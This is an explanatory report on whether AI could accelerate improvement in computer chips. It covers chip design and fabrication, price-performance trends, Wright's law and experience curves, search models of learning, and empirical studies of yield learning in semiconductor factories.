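# Whether AI could speed up the improvement of computer hardware

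## How chips are designed and made, and how their improvement is measured

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors, the switches that do its arithmetic. Chips have become faster and cheaper for about sixty years, partly through research and partly through experience in making them. Engineers now use AI in several parts of this work. Whether AI could make chips improve faster depends on which parts it helps with and whether it provides a one-time gain or continuing gains.

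AI chips are processors specialised for the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI systems require, many of which run at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a handful of companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design these chips, and nearly all of them use the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and its hardware, is the source of most of the current figures below.

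### From architecture to packaged chip

Designers begin with a chip's architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how data will move between the two. They then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the chip's logic does with each value at each tick of its clock. RTL looks much like software, and engineers check it in similar ways. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie describe simulations, automatic scans of the code for errors, and formal proofs about parts of the logic.

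Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the RTL code into a physical layout by translating it into logic gates, placing each gate on the chip and routing the wires between them. Designers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA), and often revise it. They also have to follow the factory's rules, which come in a design kit for a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. When the layout passes every check, the designers send it off for manufacturing, a step called tape-out.

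Different firms handle different parts of the work. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless", meaning they design AI chips but don't own factories to make them. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) names Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA as the three companies that dominate EDA software.

Estimates of how long it takes to design a chip vary with what counts as the start. Grunewald and Phenicie say a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer to design, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says it usually takes two to three years to get from concept to tape-out. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño, its own chip, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team.

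After tape-out, mask makers produce a set of photomasks, plates that work like stencils for light. The foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, coats a silicon disc called a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through the first mask. It develops the pattern, etches away the material under the gaps, implants impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat and starts again with another mask. The early layers form the transistors and the later ones the wiring. Other firms make the machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment that the most advanced chips require. Bown and Wang put the cost of a leading-edge factory, or fab, above $20 billion.

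A fab takes 1 to 1.5 days on average to process one mask layer, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from ECIA, an electronic components trade association. A chip made on a 7-nanometre process has 80 to 85 layers, so one wafer takes roughly 80 to 130 days to process. The biggest delays come from waiting between steps, and a new process runs more slowly than a mature one.

The finished wafer holds dozens of large chips, or dies. Workers test them, saw the wafer apart and send the good dies on for packaging. For an AI chip, packaging includes mounting the logic dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data allows one to four weeks for testing and sawing, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests. Including fabrication, it therefore takes roughly five to seven months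 to turn a blank wafer into finished AI chips.

Volume production starts even later, because the designer first has to test early samples and correct their faults. Nvidia's Rubin processor is a recent example. In *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, Tom's Hardware quoted the company's finance chief as saying that the chips were already "in fab" and would enter volume production the next year. In 2026 Nvidia announced that its system builders had reached full-scale production.

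### Four measures of progress

Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years (Pillai, *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, 2013). The industry kept roughly to the second version of "Moore's law" for half a century, but this required a growing research effort.

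Each new node now adds less density than before. By TSMC's own figures, its 7-nanometre process fitted three times as much logic into the same area as its 16-nanometre process, two generations earlier. N3E, a version of the 3-nanometre process, fitted about 1.6 times as much as the 5-nanometre one. N2P, a 2-nanometre version, fits 1.2 times as much logic as N3E, but the density of a whole chip rises only 1.15 times. (The nanometre figures are now product names and don't give the size of any part of the transistor.) TSMC began volume production of its first 2-nanometre process in 2025 and plans a successor, A14, for 2028, with a little over 20% more logic density. That is an increase of 6 or 7% a year over three years, compared with 41% a year for a doubling every two years.

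Energy per operation matters because a data centre has a limited electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs up to 1.4 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers per second for each watt. That is about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. The efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware has grown by about 40% a year, doubling about every two years.

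Cost per working chip is the cost of manufacturing a chip that passes its tests, including the cost of those that fail. It depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, for example, uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, from a wafer that costs $17,000. About 62 dies of that size fit on one wafer. At a yield of 60%, Epoch AI's central assumption, 37 work, so each working die costs about $460 and the pair a little over $900.

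The logic dies account for a small part of the B200's production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and about $1,000 for failed packages, whose dies and memory the maker can't recover.

Price-performance, the measure that matters most to a buyer, is the computation delivered per dollar of hardware, usually given in operations per second per dollar. It uses a chip's selling price, which is $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, rather than the cost of making it, and the two can differ widely.

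In Epoch AI's latest estimate, the price-performance of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent on them. It measured computing power in "bit-operations", multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the precision of its arithmetic therefore counts as no improvement. This is sensible because AI chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits and cannot go much lower.

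It is hard to tell how much of the recent pace is new, because only one of Epoch AI's two figures for longer periods is slower. Its overview of AI chips shows performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing 32% a year. But its comparison of Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with the GB300 from 2025 shows a 37-fold increase, which averages about 49% a year, the same as the recent pace.

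All these figures rest on the peak speeds in the makers' specifications, which real workloads seldom reach. They also vary with profit margins. Google's TPU v6e delivers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include a large margin. If buyers switched from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured price-performance would rise without any advance in technology. A chip's performance also depends on more than arithmetic speed. The November 2026 listing on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

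Price-performance is also different from total computing power. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). More than half of this growth comes from higher spending. Only the part that comes from better value per dollar counts as hardware improvement in this report.

### What goes into price-performance

For the logic part of a chip, price-performance is a product of a few factors:

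operations per second per dollar = (operations per second per transistor) × (transistors per mm²) × (working mm² per wafer) ÷ (dollars per wafer)

The first factor is design efficiency, or how much useful work the designers get out of each transistor. The second is density. The third is wafer area multiplied by yield, and the last is wafer cost.

AI can help at three stages. In circuit design, it can help write RTL, choose architectures and arrange layouts, which raises design efficiency. In process development, the source of gains in density, it can help engineers find the materials, transistor shapes and machine settings for a new node. In factory operation, it can help spot defects, tune machines and schedule the flow of wafers, which raises yield and lowers the cost per wafer. Production costs also fall as factories produce more, which is known as Wright's law, and any gain from AI in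 factory operation adds to that effect.

A higher wafer price can offset the savings from higher transistor density. Epoch AI's median prices are $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. The 3-nanometre wafer costs 14% more but has about 1.6 times the logic density, so each transistor is nearly 30% cheaper. If density rose by only 20%, a wafer price increase of more than 20% would make each transistor more expensive.

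They also differ in how much they can improve the price-performance of a modern AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up only 13 to 14% of the component cost of AI chips. If every die on a B200 wafer worked, the chip's total manufacturing cost would fall by only 6 or 7%. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% would save more, around $750 per chip, or 12%, because a failed package also wastes the expensive memory inside it. Improvements in design efficiency and density raise the output of the whole package. A design that gets 10% more work out of the same transistors improves price-performance by about 10%, as long as the memory can supply data fast enough.

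Pillai studied Intel and AMD processors from 1971 to 2008 and separated the effect of better manufacturing equipment, which made transistors smaller, from how efficiently designers used the extra transistors. Performance grew by about 28% a year until 1989, 50% a year in the 1990s and 23% a year after 2000. In Pillai's model, the acceleration came from equipment makers introducing new generations faster. The slowdown came from design, while transistors kept shrinking. Intel's established approach reached a heat limit with the Pentium 4, and its replacement, putting several processor cores on one chip, used the additional transistors less efficiently. Similarly, if AI speeds up one factor, another could still limit overall improvement.

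### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time gain, after which improvement continues at the old rate. A growth effect is a lasting increase in the yearly rate. Suppose that price-performance improves by 40% a year, a round number between Epoch AI's two trends. If AI made every chip 20% better once, that would be a level effect, whereas raising the yearly rate to 45% would be a growth effect.

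| | Old trend | Level effect: 20% once | Growth effect: 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After 1 year | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| After 5 years | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| After 10 years | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| After 20 years | 837 | 1,004 | 1,688 |

The one-time gain equals a constant head start of about six and a half months. The growth effect is smaller than the one-time gain for the first five years, but after twenty years it has doubled the result.

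A better layout tool would normally produce a level effect, a one-time improvement in chips that is complete once every designer uses the tool. If AI kept producing new gains of similar size every year, however, the result would be a growth effect for as long as those gains continued.

Faster design might or might not raise the rate at which chips improve. Suppose each generation of chips doubles price-performance. If the time between generations fell from 24 months to 18, price-performance would grow 59% a year instead of 41%, which is a growth effect. But if most of each doubling came from a new process node, and the nodes arrived no sooner than before, faster design would only bring each chip to market some months earlier.

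An increase of five percentage points, like the one in the table, would be hard to detect in recent data. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because growth has varied this much, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the 49% trend runs from 36% to 66%, which is too wide for such an increase to stand out.

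## How cost falls with production experience

Epoch AI's trends measure improvement over time. Economists and engineers often measure it against the total number of units ever made instead, because the unit cost of many products falls by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles. This pattern is called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes Wright's original claim as covering only one model of aeroplane built in one plant, whose cost fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright went on to run American aircraft production during the Second World War, when government officials used Wright's law to negotiate prices with manufacturers. Researchers have since applied the law to whole industries, so "experience" can now mean the combined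 output of all producers to date.

### The arithmetic

In symbols, Wright's law is

c(Q) = c1·Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output (all the units made so far), c1 is the cost of the first unit, and b is a constant that sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) is 0.8, which gives b = 0.32.

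Suppose cumulative output grows by 40% a year, so that it doubles about every two years. Each year then multiplies cost by 1.4^(−0.32), or 0.90, a fall of about 10%. For cost to fall as much in one year as it otherwise would in two, cumulative output would have to grow by 96% a year (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Alternatively, the learning rate would have to rise from 20% to 36%, because two successive falls of 20% leave 64% of the original cost. Either change would make cost fall by a little under 20% a year.

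Growth of 96% a year is hard to keep up. In ten years it multiplies cumulative output by 837, compared with 29 at 40% growth. A learning rate of 36% is at least within the range seen in other products. The exponents fitted to 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) correspond to learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels and over 40% for transistors. But these differences between products give little idea of whether one industry could raise its own rate.

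Under this formula, AI could make costs fall faster in several ways. It could raise production volume, since demand for AI already brings chip factories more orders. It could help engineers learn more from each unit. Or it could add to the experience that counts towards Q, if factories that now learn separately pooled what they know.

Extra output makes cost fall faster in the long run only if output also keeps growing faster. If AI demand doubled an industry's yearly output once, and output then went on growing at 40% a year, cumulative output would end up at twice its old path. Cost would end up 20% below its old path but would then fall no faster than before. If yearly output stopped growing, cost would keep falling but ever more slowly, because each year's production would add a smaller proportion to the cumulative total. In the example above, the yearly fall would shrink from 10% to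 about 2.4% by the tenth year.

### Output or the calendar

The alternative to Wright's law is a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much of it people make. A surge in orders for AI chips should speed up progress in making them if cost depends on output, as in Wright's law, but not if it depends only on time.

Most data can't separate the effect of production experience from the effect of time. When cumulative output grows at a steady rate, every doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. By this reasoning, the exponent b in Wright's law should equal the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly growth rate of cumulative output, with both in logarithms. For solar panels, the data that Lafond,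 Bailey and colleagues used give 0.121 ÷ 0.318 = 0.38, and fitting Wright's law directly gives the same value.

Booms and slumps in production mostly don't help separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because cumulative output is a running total, which smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. It implies that if production grows by about 40% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative output swings only about two-fifths as much as that of production. Cumulative output therefore looks very much like a straight trend in time.

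Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known test of the two laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the forecast errors.

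Besides Wright's and Moore's laws, Nagy and colleagues tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on yearly output (which represents economies of scale rather than learning), and two combined rules. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind and somewhat worse at long range. The yearly-output rule did worse at short range but not badly overall, so some of the apparent effect of learning may come from economies of scale. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the rules.

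This comparison also favored Wright's law because its forecasts used the cumulative output that industries actually went on to reach, which a real forecaster could not know. Moore's law needed only the date. Lafond and colleagues explicitly made the same assumption in their test on 51 products, and Wright's law was still only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

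Both laws can err in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgments and forecasts from both laws with the later costs of six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

None of this shows what would happen if AI changed the growth of output. Nagy and colleagues note that if the growth of solar panel production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would not, but their database contains too few such changes to decide between the two. They lean towards Wright's law over long periods, partly because information technology has improved at an accelerating rate over many decades, which Moore's law can't describe because it assumes a fixed yearly percentage.

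### Whether experience causes the fall

Even if Wright's law fit the data perfectly, that wouldn't show that making more units lowers cost. For milk, the fitted exponent in the 51-product data corresponds to a learning rate of 83%, because the measure of its cost fell by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year. Under Wright's law, experience explains that entire decline, but milk production far more likely improved for other reasons.

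There is also a problem of direction. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling cost raises output as well as the other way round. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, objected that estimated learning rates mix all of this together. In Nordhaus's model, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set it out, cost falls partly through learning, with exponent b, and partly at a yearly rate a that has nothing to do with the industry's own output. Demand grows at a rate d by itself. It also responds to price, with an elasticity ε, meaning that sales rise by ε% when the price falls by 1%. An analyst who fits Wright's law to the resulting data will find an exponent of

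(a + b·d) ÷ (a·ε + d)

which equals the true b when a is zero, but can otherwise be far from it.

In an industry that learns nothing from production, b is zero. If outside progress lowers its cost by about 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year independently of price, and the elasticity is 1, then output grows by about 15% a year. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one-third, so the analyst would report a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly Wright's figure, although the true rate is zero.

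Adding a time trend to the analysis to account for outside progress doesn't reliably isolate the effect of learning, because experience itself usually follows a similar trend. The estimates therefore change a lot with small changes in method.

Researchers need a case in which output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American arms production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and factories made what was needed on the battlefield. When the War Production Board restated its criteria for placing contracts in March 1942, it put speed of delivery first and did not include price. Later in the war, orders levelled off or fell, which broke the usual link between experience and time.

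Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output dropped, roughly in line with the total number built. This is what one would expect if the savings came from experience rather than from running a factory at high volume.

The study estimated how much cost fell with production experience in each of three sets of records, after controlling for a common time trend.

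| Wartime records | Measure of cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products of all kinds | Unit cost, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| Seven branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally, and the journal version of their study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. The learning rates in the table are much lower than the traditional 20%, a figure the labour data also give if one leaves out the time trend.

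With an even split, experience would account for half of the 10% annual fall in cost in the earlier example. Raising the growth of cumulative output from 40% to 96% a year would double only that half, so cost would fall by about 15% a year instead of nearly 20%.

The split is a rough average across products that varied a great deal. The contract-price result is also fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend. Individual cases conflict too. Kazuhiro Mishina's earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. Finally, the effect of experience in these estimates includes the effects of anything else that grew along with it, including research on how to make the product.

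Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers. Chipmakers replace both their designs and their processes every few years, so some of what a factory learns on one generation may be of little use on the next.

Research can also lower cost before there is any production to learn from. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was making them commercially. The improvements came from research and development, through new materials, process changes and smaller features. Chipmakers use all three methods, and have raised transistor density since the 1960s by making features smaller.

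Production still matters, because firms pay for research partly in proportion to what they expect to sell. A study of a large chemical company by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer discuss, found the closest link between experience and cost among products that had their own process research projects. High production volume made the research worth doing. On that view, booming sales of AI chips could speed up progress even if workers learned nothing from making them, because a 1% saving is worth more on a larger output.

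### Learning as a search

One family of models uses trial and error to explain why cost follows a power of cumulative output. In Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), a manufacturer searches at random through a fixed population of possible methods and keeps a new method only if it is cheaper than the current one.

In the simplest case, a product has one component, and its cost under a new method is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random trial has a probability c of beating it, and a successful trial halves the cost on average. The expected improvement per trial is therefore c × c/2. As the cost falls, successes still halve it on average but become rarer, so the expected cost follows a power law. After t trials it is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is one-tenth after 9 trials and one-hundredth after 99. In the long run, halving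 the expected cost requires doubling the total number of trials.

That is a learning rate of 50% per doubling of trials, which is much faster than in most industries. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) showed how links between components slow improvement. In its model, changing one component also changes the costs of others that depend on it, so each trial redraws the costs of a cluster of d components. The manufacturer accepts the change only if the cluster's total cost falls, and getting several good draws together is much less likely than getting one.

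The exponent in this model is

b = 1 ÷ (γ·d)

where γ measures how rare good methods are for a single component. If γ·d is 1, the learning rate is 50%, as in the simplest case. If γ·d is 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many trials, and the learning rate is about 21%. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate, although a product with more of them takes longer to get going.

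Real designs have some components with many links and others with few. A component can improve whenever a trial changes any cluster that includes it, so the easiest of those clusters to improve determines how fast the component improves. The slowest-improving component then determines how fast the whole product improves, because its share of the total cost grows as everything else gets cheaper. If only one component is this slow, the product's cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. If several are equally slow, the cost falls more steadily. Basnet and Magee's *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* tested the idea with data on different technologies and found that interactions slow improvement.

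In these models, improvement depends on the number of trials, and cumulative output is only a proxy for that number. McNerney and colleagues note that investment, research spending or even time could serve instead. Since a laboratory can run trials without selling anything, the models partly explain Funk and Magee's cases. They also suggest a way AI could improve chips without anyone making more of them.

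### Cheaper trials and better ones

Suppose AI made trials cheap enough for engineers to run twice as many per chip produced, while output still grew 40% a year and b stayed at 0.32. Cost would fall by about 17% in the first year instead of 10%, and by 13% in the third. By the tenth year, the annual decline would be almost back to 10%. The total number of trials would then be about twice what it would have been without the change, and cost would be about 20% lower.

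So a fixed increase in trials per chip, even a large one, would speed up improvement only temporarily. Ten times as many trials per chip would eventually cut cost by a little over half, equivalent to a head start of nearly seven years. That would be very valuable, but the yearly rate of improvement would still drift back to 10%. Doubling the rate permanently would require trials per chip to rise by 40% every year, on top of the growth in output.

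Better-chosen trials can have the same limited effect. If an AI system rejected nine bad candidates out of every ten before anyone tested them, the effect in the model would be the same as running ten times as many trials.

To do more than that, AI would have to change the exponent, for example by loosening the links between components, which McNerney and colleagues suggest as a way to raise the long-run rate of improvement. With γ at 1, if each trial affected two components instead of three, the learning rate would rise from 21% to 29%. With output growing at 40% a year, cost would then fall by over 15% a year instead of under 11%, and this faster decline would continue. But the long-run rate would not rise unless the change reached the component that is slowest to improve, even if all the others became easier to improve.

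The other possibility is that a good enough searcher escapes the power law. Random trials succeed less often as the design improves because they don't use what earlier trials showed. An engineer or an AI system that starts from the current design and understands why it works should do better, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge, and they say this could alter the model's predictions. In the one-component case, if the chance of success stayed constant instead of shrinking along with the cost, every trial would bring the same expected percentage saving, and cost would fall exponentially with the number of trials. The model gives no reason to think this is achievable, but it shows why it matters whether AI's success rate holds up as the easy improvements run out.

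A fixed population of methods must also run out eventually, and Muth's theory allows that costs may stop falling. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) adds a source of new methods. In its model, applied research searches the existing distribution of methods, while basic research shifts that distribution. If both efforts stay constant, technology settles at some distance behind the best that current knowledge allows. More applied research narrows the gap, but the long-run rate of improvement depends on how fast basic knowledge advances.

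In chipmaking, tuning the machines on an existing process is a search among the possibilities that current knowledge allows, while a new transistor structure or a new way of printing features is closer to a change in those possibilities. If AI helped only with the tuning, chips would get closer to the limits of current knowledge and then improve at the old pace again. For a lasting increase in that pace, AI would also have to speed up the discovery of new materials, structures and processes.

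## What chip factories have learned from experience

Much of what people learn from experience in a chip factory leads to higher yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90% of the chips of a new type can be faulty at first, and that with experience this can fall below 10%. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to one-ninth. At the traditional learning rate of 20%, that cost reduction takes about ten doublings of cumulative output.

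Improving yield saves the most money early on, when yield is low. At a yield of 10%, the two dies in each Nvidia B200 would cost about $5,500, compared with a little over $900 at the 60% that Epoch AI assumes.

### Yield and defects

A speck of dust or a badly etched line can ruin a chip. The simplest model of yield assumes that such defects fall at random across the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single defect is enough to make a chip fail. A chip of area A then has A·D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

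Y = exp(−A·D)

At a defect density of 0.10 per cm², a chip of 8 cm², about the size of one B200 die, has 0.8 defects on average, and the yield is 45%. Halving the defect density to 0.05 raises the yield to 67%. Each wafer then has about 50% more working chips, and each one costs a third less.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 8 cm² chip | Cost saving from the last halving | Yield, 1 cm² chip | Cost saving from the last halving |
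|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | – | 82% | – |
| 0.10 | 45% | 55% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 33% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 82% | 18% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.0125 | 90% | 10% | 99% | 1% |

Large chips benefit much more than small ones from a lower defect density. But each halving of that density saves less than the one before, so learning to raise the yield of any one process eventually saves little more. Once 90% of chips work, even a perfect process would lower the cost of each working chip by only another 10%.

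Real defects are less evenly spread than the simple formula assumes. PCB007 Magazine lists other models chipmakers use, in which defects cluster or become denser towards the edge of the wafer. Clustering leaves more chips untouched for the same average number of defects, so the simple formula tends to underestimate the yield of large chips.

### Learning in memory chips

For years, discussions of learning in chipmaking relied on a single estimate that costs fall 28% each time output doubles. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which compared average prices with total output and controlled for nothing else.

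They used much better data, which recorded how many DRAM chips each firm shipped each quarter between 1974 and 1992. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is a computer's working memory. Its makers release a new generation every few years, usually with four times the capacity, and chips of the same generation are practically identical whoever makes them. The data covered 32 firms and seven generations, from 4K chips, which hold about 4,000 bits, to 16M chips, which hold about 16 million.

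Firms don't publish what a chip costs them to make, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from the market price. Their model links each firm's profit margin to its market share and to how strongly buyers respond to price. It also allows firms to sell below their current cost early on, because each chip they make now will lower their costs later. Irwin and Klenow then defined a firm's experience as

E = (own output) + α × (rivals' output in the same country) + γ × (output in other countries)

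where every output is cumulative. If α and γ were both 0, firms would learn only from their own production. If both were 1, a firm would learn as much from a rival's chip as from its own.

The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 29% across products. The average was 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned a little over three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's, whatever the rival's country. But rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so their output added more to a firm's experience than its own did. Wider sharing could be valuable because firms missed about two-thirds of what they could have learned if rivals' chips had counted in full.

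Some of these estimates are fragile. When Irwin and Klenow allowed cost to fall with time as well as with experience, the average learning rate dropped only slightly, to 18%, but the rate for 1M chips fell from 18% to 1%, and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19% to 32%. As with Wright's law in general, the effects of experience are hard to separate from those of time. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research that firms did after production began, so their estimates count any savings from that research as learning from production.

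*Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) pointed out another problem with inferring costs from prices. Most DRAM makers sold two or three generations of chips at once. If a firm made more 256K chips, it lowered the price of its own 64K and 1M chips, which gave it a reason to produce less. An economist who ignores this will misjudge the firm's profit margin, and therefore its costs.

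Accounting for a firm's several products changes the estimated learning rate a great deal, but studies disagree on the direction. For 256K chips, Siebert estimated a rate of 20.9% when the model included several products and 11.7% when it did not. An earlier working paper on 64K chips, Siebert (2002), found the opposite: 28% with several products and 51% without. The earlier model estimated how fiercely firms competed, while the later one fixed this in advance. The models that include several products are more realistic, and their estimates of 21% and 28% are reassuringly close. But the estimates range from 12% to 51% depending on the chip and model, so the usual 20% is a rough figure at best.

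### Whether experience carries over

If experience with one generation of chips also lowers the cost of making the next, the benefits of faster learning could last longer. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with the previous generation made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. This fits the history of the 64K chip market, which seven new firms entered successfully while five established ones left.

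Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found the opposite for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power and that users can erase and reprogram. Learning from one generation to the next was widespread, which Gruber suggests could explain how Intel stayed in the lead for several generations. The two studies agree that chip makers learned mostly from their own production and partly from rivals, and that it did not seem to matter much whether those rivals were foreign.

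The type of memory can't be the whole explanation, because studies of DRAM also reach different results. Siebert's 2010 study used records from the same consulting firm as Irwin and Klenow's. It found that each doubling of a firm's experience with 64K chips lowered its cost of making 256K chips by 12.7%. Irwin and Klenow's estimate for the same step was zero.

There is more agreement that the benefit doesn't last. Siebert found that experience with 64K chips helped with 256K chips but not with any later generation. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that firms were more likely to adopt a new manufacturing process if they had production experience with the immediately preceding generation, but experience with older technologies made no detectable difference. The most likely interpretation is that some experience carries over to the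 next generation and very little carries over to later ones.

### Learning takes engineering work

These estimates all use past output as a stand-in for experience. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) looked more closely at what factories do to improve. They concluded that yields rise because people work deliberately to raise them, not just as a by-product of making more chips.

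*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes an earlier version of this research. It used data that a project at the University of California, Berkeley, had collected from fabs around the world. For each new process, Hatch and Mowery recorded the defect density in the first quarter of production and how quickly it fell afterwards.

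Some defects come from stray particles. Others, called parametric errors, occur when a manufacturing step goes outside its tolerances. Parametric errors cause the most trouble in new processes because engineers don't yet fully understand the settings. Factories reduced these errors faster when they put more engineering time into experiments and organised problem-solving. Production volume alone did not determine how fast factories improved.

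But engineering time was scarce. A new process drew engineers away from the fab's older processes and disrupted learning on them. A badly prepared launch could therefore reduce the output of a factory's existing products as well as the new one.

Chipmakers also lost some knowledge when they moved a process. Most develop a new process in a separate development fab and then transfer it to a high-volume factory. Many of the steps depend on know-how that nobody can fully explain, and what engineers learn on one set of machines may not apply to another. Hatch and Mowery found that it helped to have a dedicated development fab, put it close to the factory, and use the same equipment in both.

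Good measurement may help too. Irwin and Klenow quote a 1982 account by IBM engineers, who compared each source of yield loss on a 64K chip at plants in Burlington, Vermont, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Yields rose, although the engineers also credited hard work at both plants.

Fabs that started with many defects found it hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues estimated what this cost the makers of 4M DRAM chips. They assumed that processing a wafer cost $1,000, or about $15 per chip before yield losses. On that assumption, one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the best fab in the sample. Coming to market late usually cost even more, because prices fell quickly after a new chip appeared.

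The results were weaker for makers of custom chips, who changed their processes more often and in smaller steps. Even among the other firms, the recommended practices left large differences unexplained.

These findings make AI look more useful than the output-based studies do, because better analysis would add little if learning simply followed from volume. If learning instead depends on scarce engineering time, AI that takes over part of the analysis could help yields rise faster on new processes without slowing progress on old ones. But engineers would still have to make real chips to find out whether a change works, and these experiments take up machines that could otherwise make chips for sale.

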